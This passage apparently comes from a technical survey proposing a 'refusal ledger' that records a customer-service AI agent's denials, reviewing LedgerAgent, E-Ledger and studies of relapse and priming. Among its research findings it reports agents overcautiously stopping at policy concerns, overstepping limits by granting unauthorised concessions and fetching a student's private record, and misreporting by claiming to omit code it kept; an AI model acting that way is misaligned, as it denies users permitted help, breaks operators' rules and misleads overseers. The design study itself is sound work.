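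The comparison is limited because a truth maintenance system receives its justifications in a formal language and updates its beliefs automatically, whereas a company's policy is ordinary prose and a model can disregard an entry. These systems also treat every statement as a symbol with no internal meaning. De Kleer's system would store "refund my ticket" and "cancel SI5UKW" as unrelated items unless the program using it linked them, which is another reason to normalise requests before storing them.

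### What existing formats leave out

Several existing formats record refusals or the state of a conversation, but their designers had other readers in mind. Kamimura's is for outside auditors. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It addresses the problem that when a company claims its AI system refuses harmful requests, outsiders have no means of checking. The system would log each attempt before any safety check begins, and then log exactly one outcome for it:

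attempts = denials + generated outputs + errors

If a logged attempt has no outcome, the log is incomplete or the request is still in progress. A refusal ledger could use the same check. If a customer has made five requests and the agent's actions and ledger entries account for only four, the software may have missed a denial. As Kamimura acknowledges, the check can't reveal an attempt that nobody logged.

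A model would get little use from such a log. It stores the request only as a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text, so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful prompts. But rewording a request produces an unrelated hash, so software could not match the new version to the original. The policy identifier and the reason are optional, and the reason in the draft's example, "Content policy violation detected", doesn't indicate what would change the answer. The format has no standard fields for the facts, the scope, a reopening condition or the current status, though developers can add their own. The draft lists no known external implementations.

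*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) covers agents' actions, which are closer to cancelling a ticket. In this format, an operator stages attacks on its own system and publishes a signed record of each attack, the rule that should stop it and the exact error message the system returned. The record contains more detail about the refusal than Kamimura's requires, but it documents staged attacks, not customer requests. It has no reopening condition either, but doesn't need one, because the system should refuse the same attack every time.

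The closest match in working software is the denial tracker in *agent-code 0.2.1*, a programming agent that runs in a terminal. When the agent is denied permission to use a tool, the tracker records the tool, an identifier for the call, the reason, the time and a summary of what the call would have done. Its stated purpose is to report denials to the user and to programs built on the agent. The reason is free text, and the tracker has no separate fields for the rule, the facts, who or what made the decision, the scope, a reopening condition or the status.

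The tracker's summaries are also too short for comparing requests. It keeps only the first 100 characters of a command, so two long commands that differ only after that point look the same. For a file edit, it keeps only the file's location, so correcting a typo and deleting all the file's contents produce identical summaries. The tracker also discards its oldest records once it reaches a set limit, though it keeps a count of all denials. That is reasonable for a report on recent activity, but in a refusal ledger it would let a customer remove an early denial by making enough trivial requests.

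Tannenbaum's design comes closest to how a ledger should record facts. The conversation state stores a customer's needs and constraints, along with the turn that supports each value and whether the customer stated it explicitly. Unknown values stay unknown, and the agent must not silently turn a guess into a confirmed fact. The design is untested, and its motivation was the author's own product, a sales agent called Javo. Its main weakness for a ledger is that a customer's explicit statement may be false.

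The conversation state, like the record of facts that Uddin and colleagues built, has no field for the agent's decisions. It therefore doesn't record the rule behind a denial or the denial's scope, status and reopening condition. At each step, the system works out again which actions the policy allows, given the state and the current business facts.

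## Who writes the ledger and how it is updated

Something has to fill in the ten fields of entry D1 during the conversation. The agent's own model could do this, or a second model that reads the transcript, or ordinary code triggered by an event such as a policy gate blocking a tool call. The choice matters because refusals arise in different ways. In the record that Uddin and colleagues publish, the model proposed the cancellation that Amelia Rossi first requested, and the gate stopped the call and returned a reason. The model refused her later demand for retroactive insurance only in words, so there was no tool call for a gate to block.

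### The agent as its own record-keeper

Having the agent's model write an entry whenever it refuses takes the least computation. The model could call a tool, or add a structured block to its reply that the software removes before the customer sees it. This lengthens the output slightly but needs no extra model call. This method can also cover every kind of refusal, including those made only in words.

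But models keep such records badly. When Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, asked an untrained model with 8 billion parameters to track a user's changing constraints, its record was exactly right 0.3% of the time, because it left out rules, invented others and never listed a withdrawn one. A larger model would probably do better, but its roles would still conflict. If Rossi convinced the model that late insurance was acceptable, the same misjudgement would lead it to lift D1, so the ledger would not prevent the mistake.

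A model's text is also an unreliable guide to its actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares agents' refusals in chat with their tool calls. In one case, a user asked for a student's private details with no authorisation note. The model replied that the request didn't need one and looked up the private record twice. A model that makes up a justification for acting could also make one up for refusing. If an agent declined in chat but made the call anyway, a ledger entry based only on its text would record a denial that never took effect. Whatever writes the ledger therefore needs to check both the text and the tool calls.

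### A second model that reads the transcript

A separate model's only task is to detect whether the agent has just refused something, because it doesn't also have to answer the customer. It can catch refusals in words, and blocked tool calls too if the transcript includes them. Using a separate model adds at least one model call per turn.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes E-Ledger, a system for office tasks such as transferring equipment between employees. One instance of the model proposes actions, and another collects the facts that a code-based policy check needs. A third, the record-keeper, reads each tool response and updates the ledger, keeping the evidence for every change. The whole system cost 1.7 to 2.3 times as much to run as a plain agent, depending on the model, so the record-keeper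 alone would cost less. When Gao and colleagues removed the record-keeper, the share of tasks completed without breaking a policy fell from 75% to 65%, a difference of two tasks out of 20. The ledger in this test held facts about company records, not refusals.

E-Ledger also logs every proposal that fails the policy check, together with the state of the ledger at the time. This log is close to a list of denials, but another model reads it between runs to find out why proposals failed and to suggest better instructions or policy code. The working agent gets each rejection as feedback when it happens, not as a standing list.

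Refusals in words can be hard to identify. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, separates explicit ones such as "I can't help with that" from implicit ones such as "I don't feel comfortable", and notes that some contain no refusal phrase at all. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has stricter labelling rules. The labeller must find the first clause in which the assistant declines and copy 4 to 12 consecutive words from it exactly. A lecture, a redirect or a safer alternative doesn't count unless the assistant also declines. Under this rule, if an agent answered Rossi's demand for a voucher with the address of the complaints department, no entry would be generated, though she could reasonably take that answer as a refusal.

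Requiring an exact quotation in the ledger would be useful because ordinary code can check that the words appear in the agent's message. This would prevent the second model from inventing a sentence, though it could still misread one. The second model should also see no more of the conversation than it needs, since a customer's messages might mislead it as easily as they mislead the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends that a reviewer approving cybersecurity actions get the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it.

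Research on dialogue state tracking suggests that the second model should write only what has changed instead of rewriting the whole ledger every turn. *Fast and Scalable Dialogue State Tracking with Explicit Modular Decomposition* (2020) describes a tracker that regenerated the full state each turn and recorded a customer's requirement for hotel internet correctly at turn 1 but incorrectly at turn 8. In a refusal ledger, a similar error could erase a denial that nobody had reconsidered. Writing only the changes reduces this risk, but errors in the record can still build up, as they did over longer conversations in *Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* (2021). The software therefore needs a way to correct entries as well as add them.

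### Code triggered by events

Code that writes the ledger needs no extra model call, always produces the same entry from the same event, and isn't affected by how persuasive a message is. But it handles only the events its developers anticipated. The clearest example is a blocked tool call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates for τ²-bench's airline tasks that read the relevant booking before a proposed change, then allow the call or reject it with a structured reason. A ledger could store that reason along with the tool's name and arguments, which already describe the request in a standard form. A human's rejection of a proposed call could trigger an entry in the same way.

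A refusal in words doesn't trigger a ledger update unless code also searches the agent's messages for it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched 450 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for phrases like "I cannot" and "I am unable to". The search found at least one refusal in 138 of them (30.7%), but it missed hedged replies. It found no refusals in one group of six conversations, although the model had hedged in three of them by mentioning its training cut-off. Such a search could also mistake "I cannot find your booking" for a denial. The models' reasons for refusing were not always correct, so an entry that copied the agent's explanation might record a wrong reason.

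The most sensible arrangement combines code with a second model. Code would record blocked calls and human rejections directly. The second model would propose entries for refusals expressed in words, and code would check them before storing them. The agent's own model could read the ledger but not edit it. No published experiment appears to have compared these arrangements for refusals.

### How LedgerAgent keeps its record

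LedgerAgent is the best-documented system in which code alone writes the ledger. The ledger is a dictionary in which every value has a fixed address, called a canonical path. Rossi's booking, for example, is at reservations.SI5UKW. For each domain, a developer writes a map from lookup tools to paths. When a lookup succeeds, the software matches the result to the call that produced it and uses the map to store the whole record at the right path.

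The software does not update the ledger after failed lookups or from the responses to actions that alter the company's data. After cancelling a booking, the agent must look it up again before the ledger shows the cancellation. Uddin and colleagues call this the observe-not-assume rule, and it prevents the ledger from recording an outcome that never happened. The software adds the full ledger to the prompt before each model call and leaves the transcript, the policy and the tool descriptions in place.

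Before any call that would change the company's data, the policy gate runs a set of predicates, which are small functions that test the proposed call against the ledger. Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 by hand, with 10 for the airline, 12 for retail, 6 for telecom and none for telehealth. The gate returns one of three outcomes:

- ALLOW: the software carries out the call unchanged.
- REVISE: the software removes the call and tells the model which predicate it violated, so that the model can propose something else.
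- BLOCK: the software stops the call and refuses the action.

Rossi's cancellation led to a BLOCK. An example of REVISE comes from Chen Silva, a retail customer who was returning a tablet and wanted the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The agent had already offered to do this, but Silva had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The gate removed the call and identified the acceptable gift card. Silva called this ridiculous but agreed, and the agent resubmitted the return.

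Rossi's case also shows that a gate can correctly block a request even when its checks are weak. The policy permits a cancellation if the airline has cancelled a flight, but the predicate Uddin and colleagues describe also looks for delayed flights, so it might allow a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate found no cancelled flight in the ledger, but the published transcript contains no flight-status lookup, so apparently nobody had checked. The same gate could therefore refuse a passenger whose flight the airline had cancelled.

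Uddin and colleagues mention predicates meant to prevent loops but don't list them. A predicate that stopped the agent from repeating a rejected call would need some memory of earlier rejections, so these predicates may be the closest LedgerAgent comes to keeping a record of refusals.

### What LedgerAgent achieved

Uddin and colleagues compared LedgerAgent with a standard agent that had the same model, policy, tools and number of model calls. They used six models and 298 tasks in four domains, with four trials per task and GPT-5-mini simulating the customer. They ran three of the models in all four domains. Each cell below gives the standard agent's percentage, then LedgerAgent's.

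| Domain | Measure | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | pass^1 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| | pass^4 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 40.0 → 56.0 | 36.0 → 40.0 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | pass^1 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 33.6 → 58.1 |
| | pass^4 | 24.6 → 41.2 | 26.3 → 35.1 | 7.0 → 21.1 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | pass^1 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 81.8 → 74.8 |
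| | pass^4 | 71.9 → 64.0 | 50.9 → 62.3 | 53.5 → 58.8 |
| Telehealth (20 tasks) | pass^1 | 15.0 → 25.0 | 20.0 → 27.5 | 18.8 → 28.8 |
| | pass^4 | 10.0 → 15.8 | 15.8 → 10.0 | 5.0 → 15.0 |

Average pass^1 across the four domains rose by 3.4 points for Kimi, 4.7 for GLM and 7.3 for MiniMax, and average pass^4 rose by 5.6, 7.6 and 8.3. These averages give telehealth's 20 tasks as much weight as telecom's 114. If every task counts equally, Kimi's gain in pass^1 shrinks to about one point. To save money, Uddin and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 only on airline and retail tasks, where GPT-4.1 gained 12.2 points in pass^1 and GPT-5.2 gained 15.5.

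In telecom, pass^1 fell for all three models, by as much as 14.3 points. One possible cause is that telecom customers can change the shared data themselves, while the ledger keeps showing the old value until the agent looks again. Uddin and colleagues also report that LedgerAgent did better on tasks that require a change to the data, including those in telecom. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in pass^1, because 94 of the 114 telecom tasks require such a change. If the improvement holds for Kimi, its score on the other 20 tasks must have fallen by the equivalent of at least 16 tasks.

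On telecom tasks, GLM and MiniMax succeeded in fewer trials overall (pass^1 fell) but completed more tasks correctly in all four trials (pass^4 rose). Consistency can therefore rise while the success rate falls, so a test of a refusal ledger needs to measure both.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the ledger and how much from the gate. Uddin and colleagues write that ablations (tests with one component removed) showed that both helped, but they don't publish the results. Telehealth offers a small clue because Pass^1 rose there by 7.5 to 10 points even though it had no predicates. On 20 tasks, however, that is at most two extra successes per round of trials.

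The ledger takes little compute to run. Uddin and colleagues list its token overhead as zero, compared with 53.1% for IRMA, a rival system with three helper agents. They acknowledge, though, that displaying the ledger makes the prompt longer. Developers also have to write the maps and predicates for each new domain.

### Where it still failed

Uddin and colleagues used a rule-based classifier to sort the failed LedgerAgent runs. Missed required actions made up 70.3% of failures, and wrong arguments, such as an incorrect payment method, made up another 20.4%. In telecom, 98.7% of failures were missed actions, typically because the agent did not grant a permission or make a required transfer. In retail, agents often agreed to change several items in an order and then transferred the customer to a human at the first payment problem, although they could have continued under the policy.

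Missed actions caused 47.7% of the airline failures. The airline domain also had the most unauthorised actions, which were often concessions to customer pushback, the kind that matter most for a refusal ledger. Agents took these actions even though they could see the facts and a gate was in place, so the ten airline predicates evidently did not cover every forbidden change. Uddin and colleagues publish no matching breakdown for the standard agent, so readers cannot tell whether the ledger and gate made premature transfers more or less common.

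Gao and colleagues found a related problem when they added E-Ledger to GPT-5.6-Terra. The share of runs that complied with policy rose from 75% to 100%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 55% to 35%, even though correct refusals count as completions. The share of tasks completed without a violation stayed at 35%. Blocking forbidden actions had not led the agent to take permitted ones instead, and they observe that this model often stopped when it met a policy concern.

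### What a refusal ledger would add

LedgerAgent appends completed changes to a history, but a blocked call leaves no entry in the ledger. After Rossi's cancellation failed, the only record of the denial was the gate's message in the transcript.

Each BLOCK would become an entry in the refusal ledger, with the violated predicate as the rule and the fields it tested as the facts. A REVISE should also get an entry, but with a narrower scope. In Silva's case, the entry would record that a refund to the Mastercard was denied but that the return itself is allowed. The agent could then recognise that the same denial covers a later request to put half of the money on the Mastercard.

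Developers should write the reopening condition for each predicate in advance rather than copy the gate's message into the ledger. The message about Rossi's booking ended with a suggestion that the agent "add insurance first if eligible", and Rossi then requested retroactive insurance. Using that phrase as the reopening condition could have led the agent to reconsider for a reason the airline doesn't accept.

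### Rejections that persist in agent frameworks

Some widely used toolkits preserve one kind of denial, a person's rejection of a tool call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, the Agents SDK, explains how a developer can mark a tool such as "cancelOrder" as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the call. If the rejection includes the setting "alwaysReject", the tool stays rejected for the rest of the run. The software stores this decision in the run's state, so it still applies if the developer saves the run and resumes it later.

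However, the setting applies to the whole tool, so using it to reject Rossi's cancellation would also block the cancellation of any other booking, including an insured one. An ordinary rejection is too narrow. According to the Python version of the guide, also called *Human-in-the-loop*, it covers only the call with that identifier, so a person has to decide again if the model proposes the same cancellation. A ledger entry would cover repeated attempts to cancel one booking and nothing else.

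The SDK also sends the model a message about each rejection, which the developer can reword. But the guides don't describe a standing list of rejections that the model can read, or any condition for reconsidering one. OpenAI distinguishes resuming a paused run from starting a new user turn, so a rejection may not carry over to the customer's next message unless the developer arranges it. A similar kit from OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, can keep approval decisions from one run to the next.

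### An update procedure

Varshney and Yadav represent a user's changing constraints as a series of edits that add, amend or revoke a constraint. When a user revokes or replaces a constraint, the software keeps the old version as a tombstone, a record that it no longer applies. Because the software computes the current state from the list of edits, it can reconstruct that state at any point. The same approach suits a refusal ledger, with five steps:

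1. Add. When the agent denies a request, the software reduces it to an action, an object, an amount and a destination, and looks for an entry that covers it. If there is none, the software creates one.
2. Merge a repeat. If an entry in force already covers the request and no relevant fact has changed, the software adds the new turn number to that entry. It lists any new claim by the customer as unconfirmed.
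3. Amend. If the grounds, the scope or the decision-maker changes but the denial stands, the software writes a new version and marks the old one as superseded.
4. Lift. If a trusted source confirms the reopening condition, the software changes the status to "open for decision". The agent then decides the request under the current policy. If it grants the request, the entry remains as a tombstone.
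5. Expire. If the request can no longer arise, or the policy sets an end date for the denial, the entry lapses. Time alone should not end a denial, or customers could get their way by waiting.

When a message renews a request and new facts arrive in the same turn, the software has to process the facts first. Otherwise it would file a justified request as a repeat. Merging repeated requests into one entry keeps a persistent customer from filling the prompt with denials, which might harden the agent against later requests.

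The table below applies the procedure to Rossi's case. The two messages, the blocked call, the refusal of insurance and the transfer come from the published run, and the other events are hypothetical.

| Event | Step | Ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In response to her first message, the model proposes the cancellation and the gate blocks it | Add | D1 denies cancellation with a refund and lists the flight status as unchecked |
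| The agent looks up the flight status and finds no cancellation | Amend | D1 now rests on all four facts |
| Her second message asks for late insurance, then cancellation | Merge a repeat | D1 lists the second request and her offer to buy insurance |
| The agent writes that it can't add insurance retroactively | Add | D2 denies retroactive insurance |
| The agent transfers her, and the supervisor upholds the refusal | Amend | D1 names the supervisor as decision-maker and keeps its reopening condition |
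| The airline cancels the flight of 16 May, and a status lookup confirms it | Lift | D1 is open for decision |
| Rossi asks again, and the agent cancels the ticket with a refund | Lift | D1 remains as a tombstone, with the reason the answer changed |
| With the ticket cancelled, there is nothing left to insure | Expire | D2 lapses |

Code that records a denial only when a tool call is blocked would have missed D2, because the agent refused the insurance only in words. Without the flight-status lookup after the airline's cancellation, D1 would have stayed in force on outdated facts, so the software should rerun the relevant lookups whenever a customer repeats a denied request.

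The ledger has no entry for the vouchers Rossi requested because the agent neither offered nor refused them in the published transcript. Comparing the number of requests with the number of outcomes, as Kamimura's log format does, would reveal the unanswered request, and the agent could then answer it.

Even if the software follows every step correctly, a reworded request may not match its entry, in which case the agent will treat it as new. A customer may also type a message that imitates a ledger entry with the status "granted", so only trusted code should be able to write to the ledger.

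## How to word the ledger and show it to the model

Before each model call, the software must turn the stored entries into text, and any text about Amelia Rossi's denied request will contain words like "cancel" and "refund". Those words might help the model avoid a cancellation, or they might make one more likely. The block of facts that Uddin and colleagues add to the prompt largely avoids this problem, because a line such as "insurance: no" doesn't describe an action. No published experiment appears to have compared ways of wording a denied request. The closest evidence comes from work in which researchers told models to avoid a word, or users withdrew an earlier requirement.

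### Naming what the model should avoid

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,500 prompts. Each prompt had one natural answer, as in "The capital of France is ___", and came with an instruction not to use that answer. The model answered each prompt 16 times.

How often it broke the rule depended on how likely it was to give the word when nobody had forbidden it. If that probability was below 20%, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers. If it was 80% or more, the figure was 44%. Rana fits a curve to the results:

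P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

P₀ is the probability of the word without the instruction, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into a probability. The curve gives a violation rate of about 17% when P₀ is 0.5 and about 45% when P₀ is 1.

Rana also checked whether naming the word had prompted the model to use it. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, compared with 13% of those where the model obeyed. Naming a word can therefore make the model more likely to use it, but in most failures the instruction lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it. The instruction still helped overall. In the group with the highest probabilities, the model would have given the word at least 80% of the time without the instruction.

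If denials work in a similar way, a ledger entry will be least effective against the requests the model would otherwise be most likely to grant. A refund request from a customer with a sad story is probably one of these. Rana recommends also filtering the model's output in critical applications, and a policy gate already does this for tool calls.

Rana also suggests leaving the word out, for example by forbidding all city names instead of "Paris", but did not test this. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would help. In that paper, instructions to avoid a concept cut explicit mentions of it to zero, compared with 10.0% when the prompt didn't include the concept, but the text still drifted slightly towards the forbidden concept (an effect size of 0.23). It drifted about as far (0.19) when the instruction described the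 concept without naming it. A vague ledger entry such as "the action requested earlier" might therefore gain nothing, and the model would find it harder to match with a renewed request.

The text between the instruction and the answer can matter too. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler, and measured how likely the word was to come next. The forbidden word became more likely in most of the models, especially when the filler was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or no effect. Some of the increase may just reflect a tendency to repeat recent words, because the main measure compares the word's probability with its level after the longest filler. A customer-service conversation resembles the same-topic condition,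 since everything Rossi writes after the first refusal is about her refund. This is a modest argument for showing the ledger close to her latest message.

### A requirement imposed and then withdrawn

A forbidden word is a simple case because the rule never changes. In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, Zhu (2026) studied relapse, which means acting on a constraint after the user has withdrawn it. Zhu's system, ReBIND, keeps a ledger of a user's requirements in programming conversations.

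Each test starts with one of 67 short Python problems. The user asks for several extra helper functions, which can be empty, and later cancels one of them by name. In the delayed version, the user makes unrelated requests before the cancellation. The model writes code only once, at the end, and a program checks whether the cancelled helper is in it. Relapse in qwen3-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, rose steeply with the number of helpers:

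| Helpers requested | Relapse, immediate cancellation | Relapse, delayed cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Two stronger models, qwen3-max and kimi-k2.7-code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 runs respectively, so their true rates are probably below about 0.5%. In a separate analysis, the small model relapsed in 23.3% of runs at the moment of cancellation, and the rate did not detectably increase as the conversation went on, so forgetting was not the main cause. In one run, the model defined the cancelled helper, described it in the code as no longer needed, and told the user it had left the helper out.

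Zhu then tested whether a reminder would help the small model:

| What the model received | Relapse |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant note of similar length | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a one-sentence tombstone | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a positive replacement | 4.7% |
| A compiled list of current requirements, in place of the conversation | 0.0% |

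The tombstone was a note that the user had revoked the requirement for that helper, with a request to follow the latest requirements. It added no information, because the conversation already contained the cancellation, but it cut relapse by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 8.5). The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.041 before adjustment and 0.083 after. Relapse was also 5.3 points lower with the tombstone than with the irrelevant note, which suggests that the tombstone's content mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

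The positive replacement stated that the helper was no longer needed, asked for lean code, and ruled out any helper the user did not still require. It beat the tombstone by 4.0 points in a comparison that Zhu labels exploratory. Both notes name the cancelled helper, so avoiding the name can't explain the difference. The clearer description of the desired code or the general ban on extra helpers may have helped, but Zhu did not test the two separately.

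Compilation eliminated relapse in all 378 usable answers, but it also removed every mention of the cancelled helper. A refusal ledger that sits beside the transcript can't do this, because Rossi's demands and the agent's refusals remain in view. Compilation also lowered the model's score the most, by 3.4 points, compared with at most 1.3 for the short notes. It made 6.0% of the model's outputs unreadable as code, compared with 0.2% for the conversation alone. In a separate experiment, compilation used 398 more tokens per task.

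That experiment also tested an automatic checker that let the model correct its code. With a checker that had no record of the cancellation, relapse was 25.0%. When the checker had access to the ledger and reported violations to the model, relapse fell to 2.5%, and compiling the requirements in advance brought it to zero. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking the model's work against the record. Software could similarly check a draft reply against a refusal ledger for promises that contradict an entry in force. This would catch promises made in words, which a policy gate on tool calls misses, but nobody appears to have tested it for refusals.

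### A standing list of rules

Varshney and Yadav tested how models handle withdrawn formatting rules in ordinary chat. Their simulated users add, change and withdraw rules, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, over four to eight turns. The model replies at every turn, unlike Zhu's. The study measured persistence, the share of active rules that a reply follows, and relapse, the share of withdrawn rules that it still follows. The relapse score excludes rules that replies often satisfy by chance.

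An untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did worse on every measure when asked to write out the current rules before each reply. Persistence fell from 79.3% to 58.7%, relapse rose from 10.9% to 16.2%, and the share of error-free conversations fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. The record it wrote was almost never right, so these results show the effect of an inaccurate ledger.

Varshney and Yadav then gave the same model an accurate record, which software compiled and placed before every user message. One version listed only the active rules, while the other also listed withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" header. They tested both on 300 conversations:

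| Record | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Active rules only | 87.7% | 14.8% |
| Active rules and a "do not follow" list | 87.1% | 38.0% |

Listing the active rules helped the model follow them, raising the share of conversations without an error from 29.0% to 39.0%. It made no clear difference to relapse, perhaps because the old rules were still in the transcript. Adding a "do not follow" list of withdrawn rules nearly tripled relapse, and in another 240 conversations relapse rose from 11.0% to 33.3%. Varshney and Yadav attribute this to priming, meaning that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule, even one telling the model not to follow it, makes the model more likely to follow it. They got similar results with the active rules on Qwen2.5-7B, but report the "do not follow" list only for Llama.

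Llama's ability to track the rules turned out to be separate from its ability to obey them. After training on examples of correct records and replies, it wrote a perfect record on 92% of turns involving familiar kinds of rule, but its relapse rate in the same conversations was 25.8%, compared with 11.0% for the untrained model. Further training on pairs of replies, one that relapsed and one that did not, cut relapse to 4.2% without improving the record. This training also left the model 6.5 points below the untrained version on a general test of following instructions.

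The training experiments also complicate the priming explanation. Varshney and Yadav trained one model to leave withdrawn rules out of its record and another to include them. The first had a relapse rate of 27.6% and the second 25.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. Mentioning a withdrawn rule is therefore not always harmful. The effect depends at least on who writes the record and how the model has learned to use it.

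### Why a short note helped and a standing list did harm

Zhu's tombstone and the "do not follow" list both name something the user has withdrawn, but relapse fell with the tombstone and rose with the list. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Zhu's tombstone note was a single sentence about one cancelled helper, shown to the model once, while the "do not follow" list was shown at every turn and could hold several rules, including old versions of rules that the user had only changed. The note recorded the cancellation and then pointed to the latest requirements. In the list, only the header separated withdrawn rules from active ones, and a small model could easily overlook it.

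The models also had different conversation histories. Zhu's model wrote nothing until the end, so its history had no examples of it following the cancelled requirement. In the chat experiment, the transcript could contain earlier replies that followed a rule before the user withdrew it, and the list might have encouraged the model to copy them. Leaving out an empty function is also a different task from dropping a stylistic habit, and the two small models may respond differently to the same wording.

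No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The two results are compatible, but they don't show how long a list can get, or how often the software can repeat it, before it starts to do harm.

### What might carry over to refusals

Priming could cause two opposite errors with a refusal ledger, depending on whether the entry is still in force. While D1 is in force, the words "cancel booking SI5UKW" might suggest the cancellation to the model, much like the "do not follow" list, and the agent would give in. Once the airline has cancelled Rossi's flight, D1 is a withdrawn constraint, and seeing it in the ledger might keep the agent refusing. This would be relapse in the sense of acting on a denial that no longer applies.

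Both predictions could be wrong. The constraints in both studies were arbitrary, whereas an airline's policy stays in the prompt and supports a denial for as long as the denial is correct. Refusing a customer also takes judgement, unlike leaving out a helper function. Zhu's stronger models handled an explicit cancellation correctly, so current commercial agents may rarely make this kind of error.

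Strong models have trouble with outdated rules that nobody has withdrawn. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which an instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify Python's print function for progress messages when every existing module used Python's logging system. Two programming agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

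The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu say the agents favor the file because they receive it as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output.

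A ledger entry could have the same advantage over a booking lookup. If the software failed to lift D1 after the airline cancelled Rossi's flight, a strong model might see the cancellation in the lookup, mention it to her and still refuse. Xu and Wu raised the share of choices that followed existing code from 4.2% to 91.4% with one sentence, which gave the code precedence over the documentation and asked the agent to report any conflict. A ledger could include a similar line giving the airline's current records precedence over its entries. The line has to specify the airline's records, or Rossi could claim that her own account of events is the current one.

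### Three renderings of the same entry

The software could show D1 to the model in at least three ways. The shortest is a list of prohibitions:

> **Denied requests. Do not carry these out:**
> Cancel booking SI5UKW and refund $124.

Another approach leaves out the denial and describes only the current position:

> **Booking SI5UKW.** Basic economy, booked on 11 May 2024, no insurance, no flight cancelled by the airline.
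> **Available now:** quote the cancellation rule, check the flight status, or transfer the customer to a supervisor.

The longest version combines the current options with the earlier decision:

> **Booking SI5UKW. Available now:** quote the cancellation rule, check the flight status, or transfer the customer to a supervisor. Consider other requests under the policy.
> **Already decided:** the agent declined to cancel the booking with a refund, because the ticket is basic economy, more than 24 hours old and uninsured, and the airline has not cancelled any flight in the booking.
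> **Decide again if:** the airline's records show a cancelled flight or an error in these facts, the rule changes, or someone with authority approves an exception.
> If this entry conflicts with the airline's current records, follow the records and report the conflict.

The evidence for each is indirect:

| Rendering | Findings in its favour | Findings against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions only | Instructions to avoid a concept eliminated explicit mentions in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* | A "do not follow" list nearly tripled relapse for Varshney and Yadav; Rana found that bans fail most often against likely answers |
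| Current position only | Compilation eliminated relapse for Zhu; a list of active rules raised persistence for Varshney and Yadav | The list of active rules did not reduce relapse while the transcript remained in view |
| Options and earlier decision | The positive replacement did better than the tombstone for Zhu; a line on precedence reversed most choices for Xu and Wu | It names the denied act, as the "do not follow" list does, and it is the longest |

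The combined version is the most promising, though nobody has tested it. The prohibition leaves out the reason for the denial, and it reads as a command, which could make an outdated entry harder to set aside. The description of the current position only states facts, so it leaves out the answer Rossi has already been given.

A similar format exists for programming agents. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's past mistakes into rules with five fields: when the rule applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage at which to apply the rule. The "instead" field gives the smallest change that avoids the bad outcome while still achieving the user's legitimate goal. For Rossi, the equivalent is to quote the rule and offer a supervisor.

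Designers should be careful about copying the other part of Zhu's positive replacement, which banned any helper that the user did not still require. The equivalent in a ledger would order the agent to refuse everything not listed as available. This might make the agent keep refusing the refund, but it would also make it refuse requests it had never considered. The combined version therefore tells the agent to consider other requests under the policy.

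### Lifted entries, length and position

When the software lifts a denial, it should keep the tombstone in storage but remove the entry from the standing list that the model sees. The result for the "do not follow" list is the main argument for this. But removing the entry leaves the agent's old refusals in the transcript, where they may continue to influence it. Zhu's results suggest adding a short notice beside the customer's latest message:

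> The airline has cancelled a flight on booking SI5UKW, so the earlier refusal no longer applies. Decide the cancellation request under the current policy.

The notice describes what has changed and leaves the decision to the agent. The software can remove the notice once the agent has decided. If Rossi later asks why the answer changed, the agent can look up the tombstone. Combining a hidden tombstone with a temporary notice is also untested.

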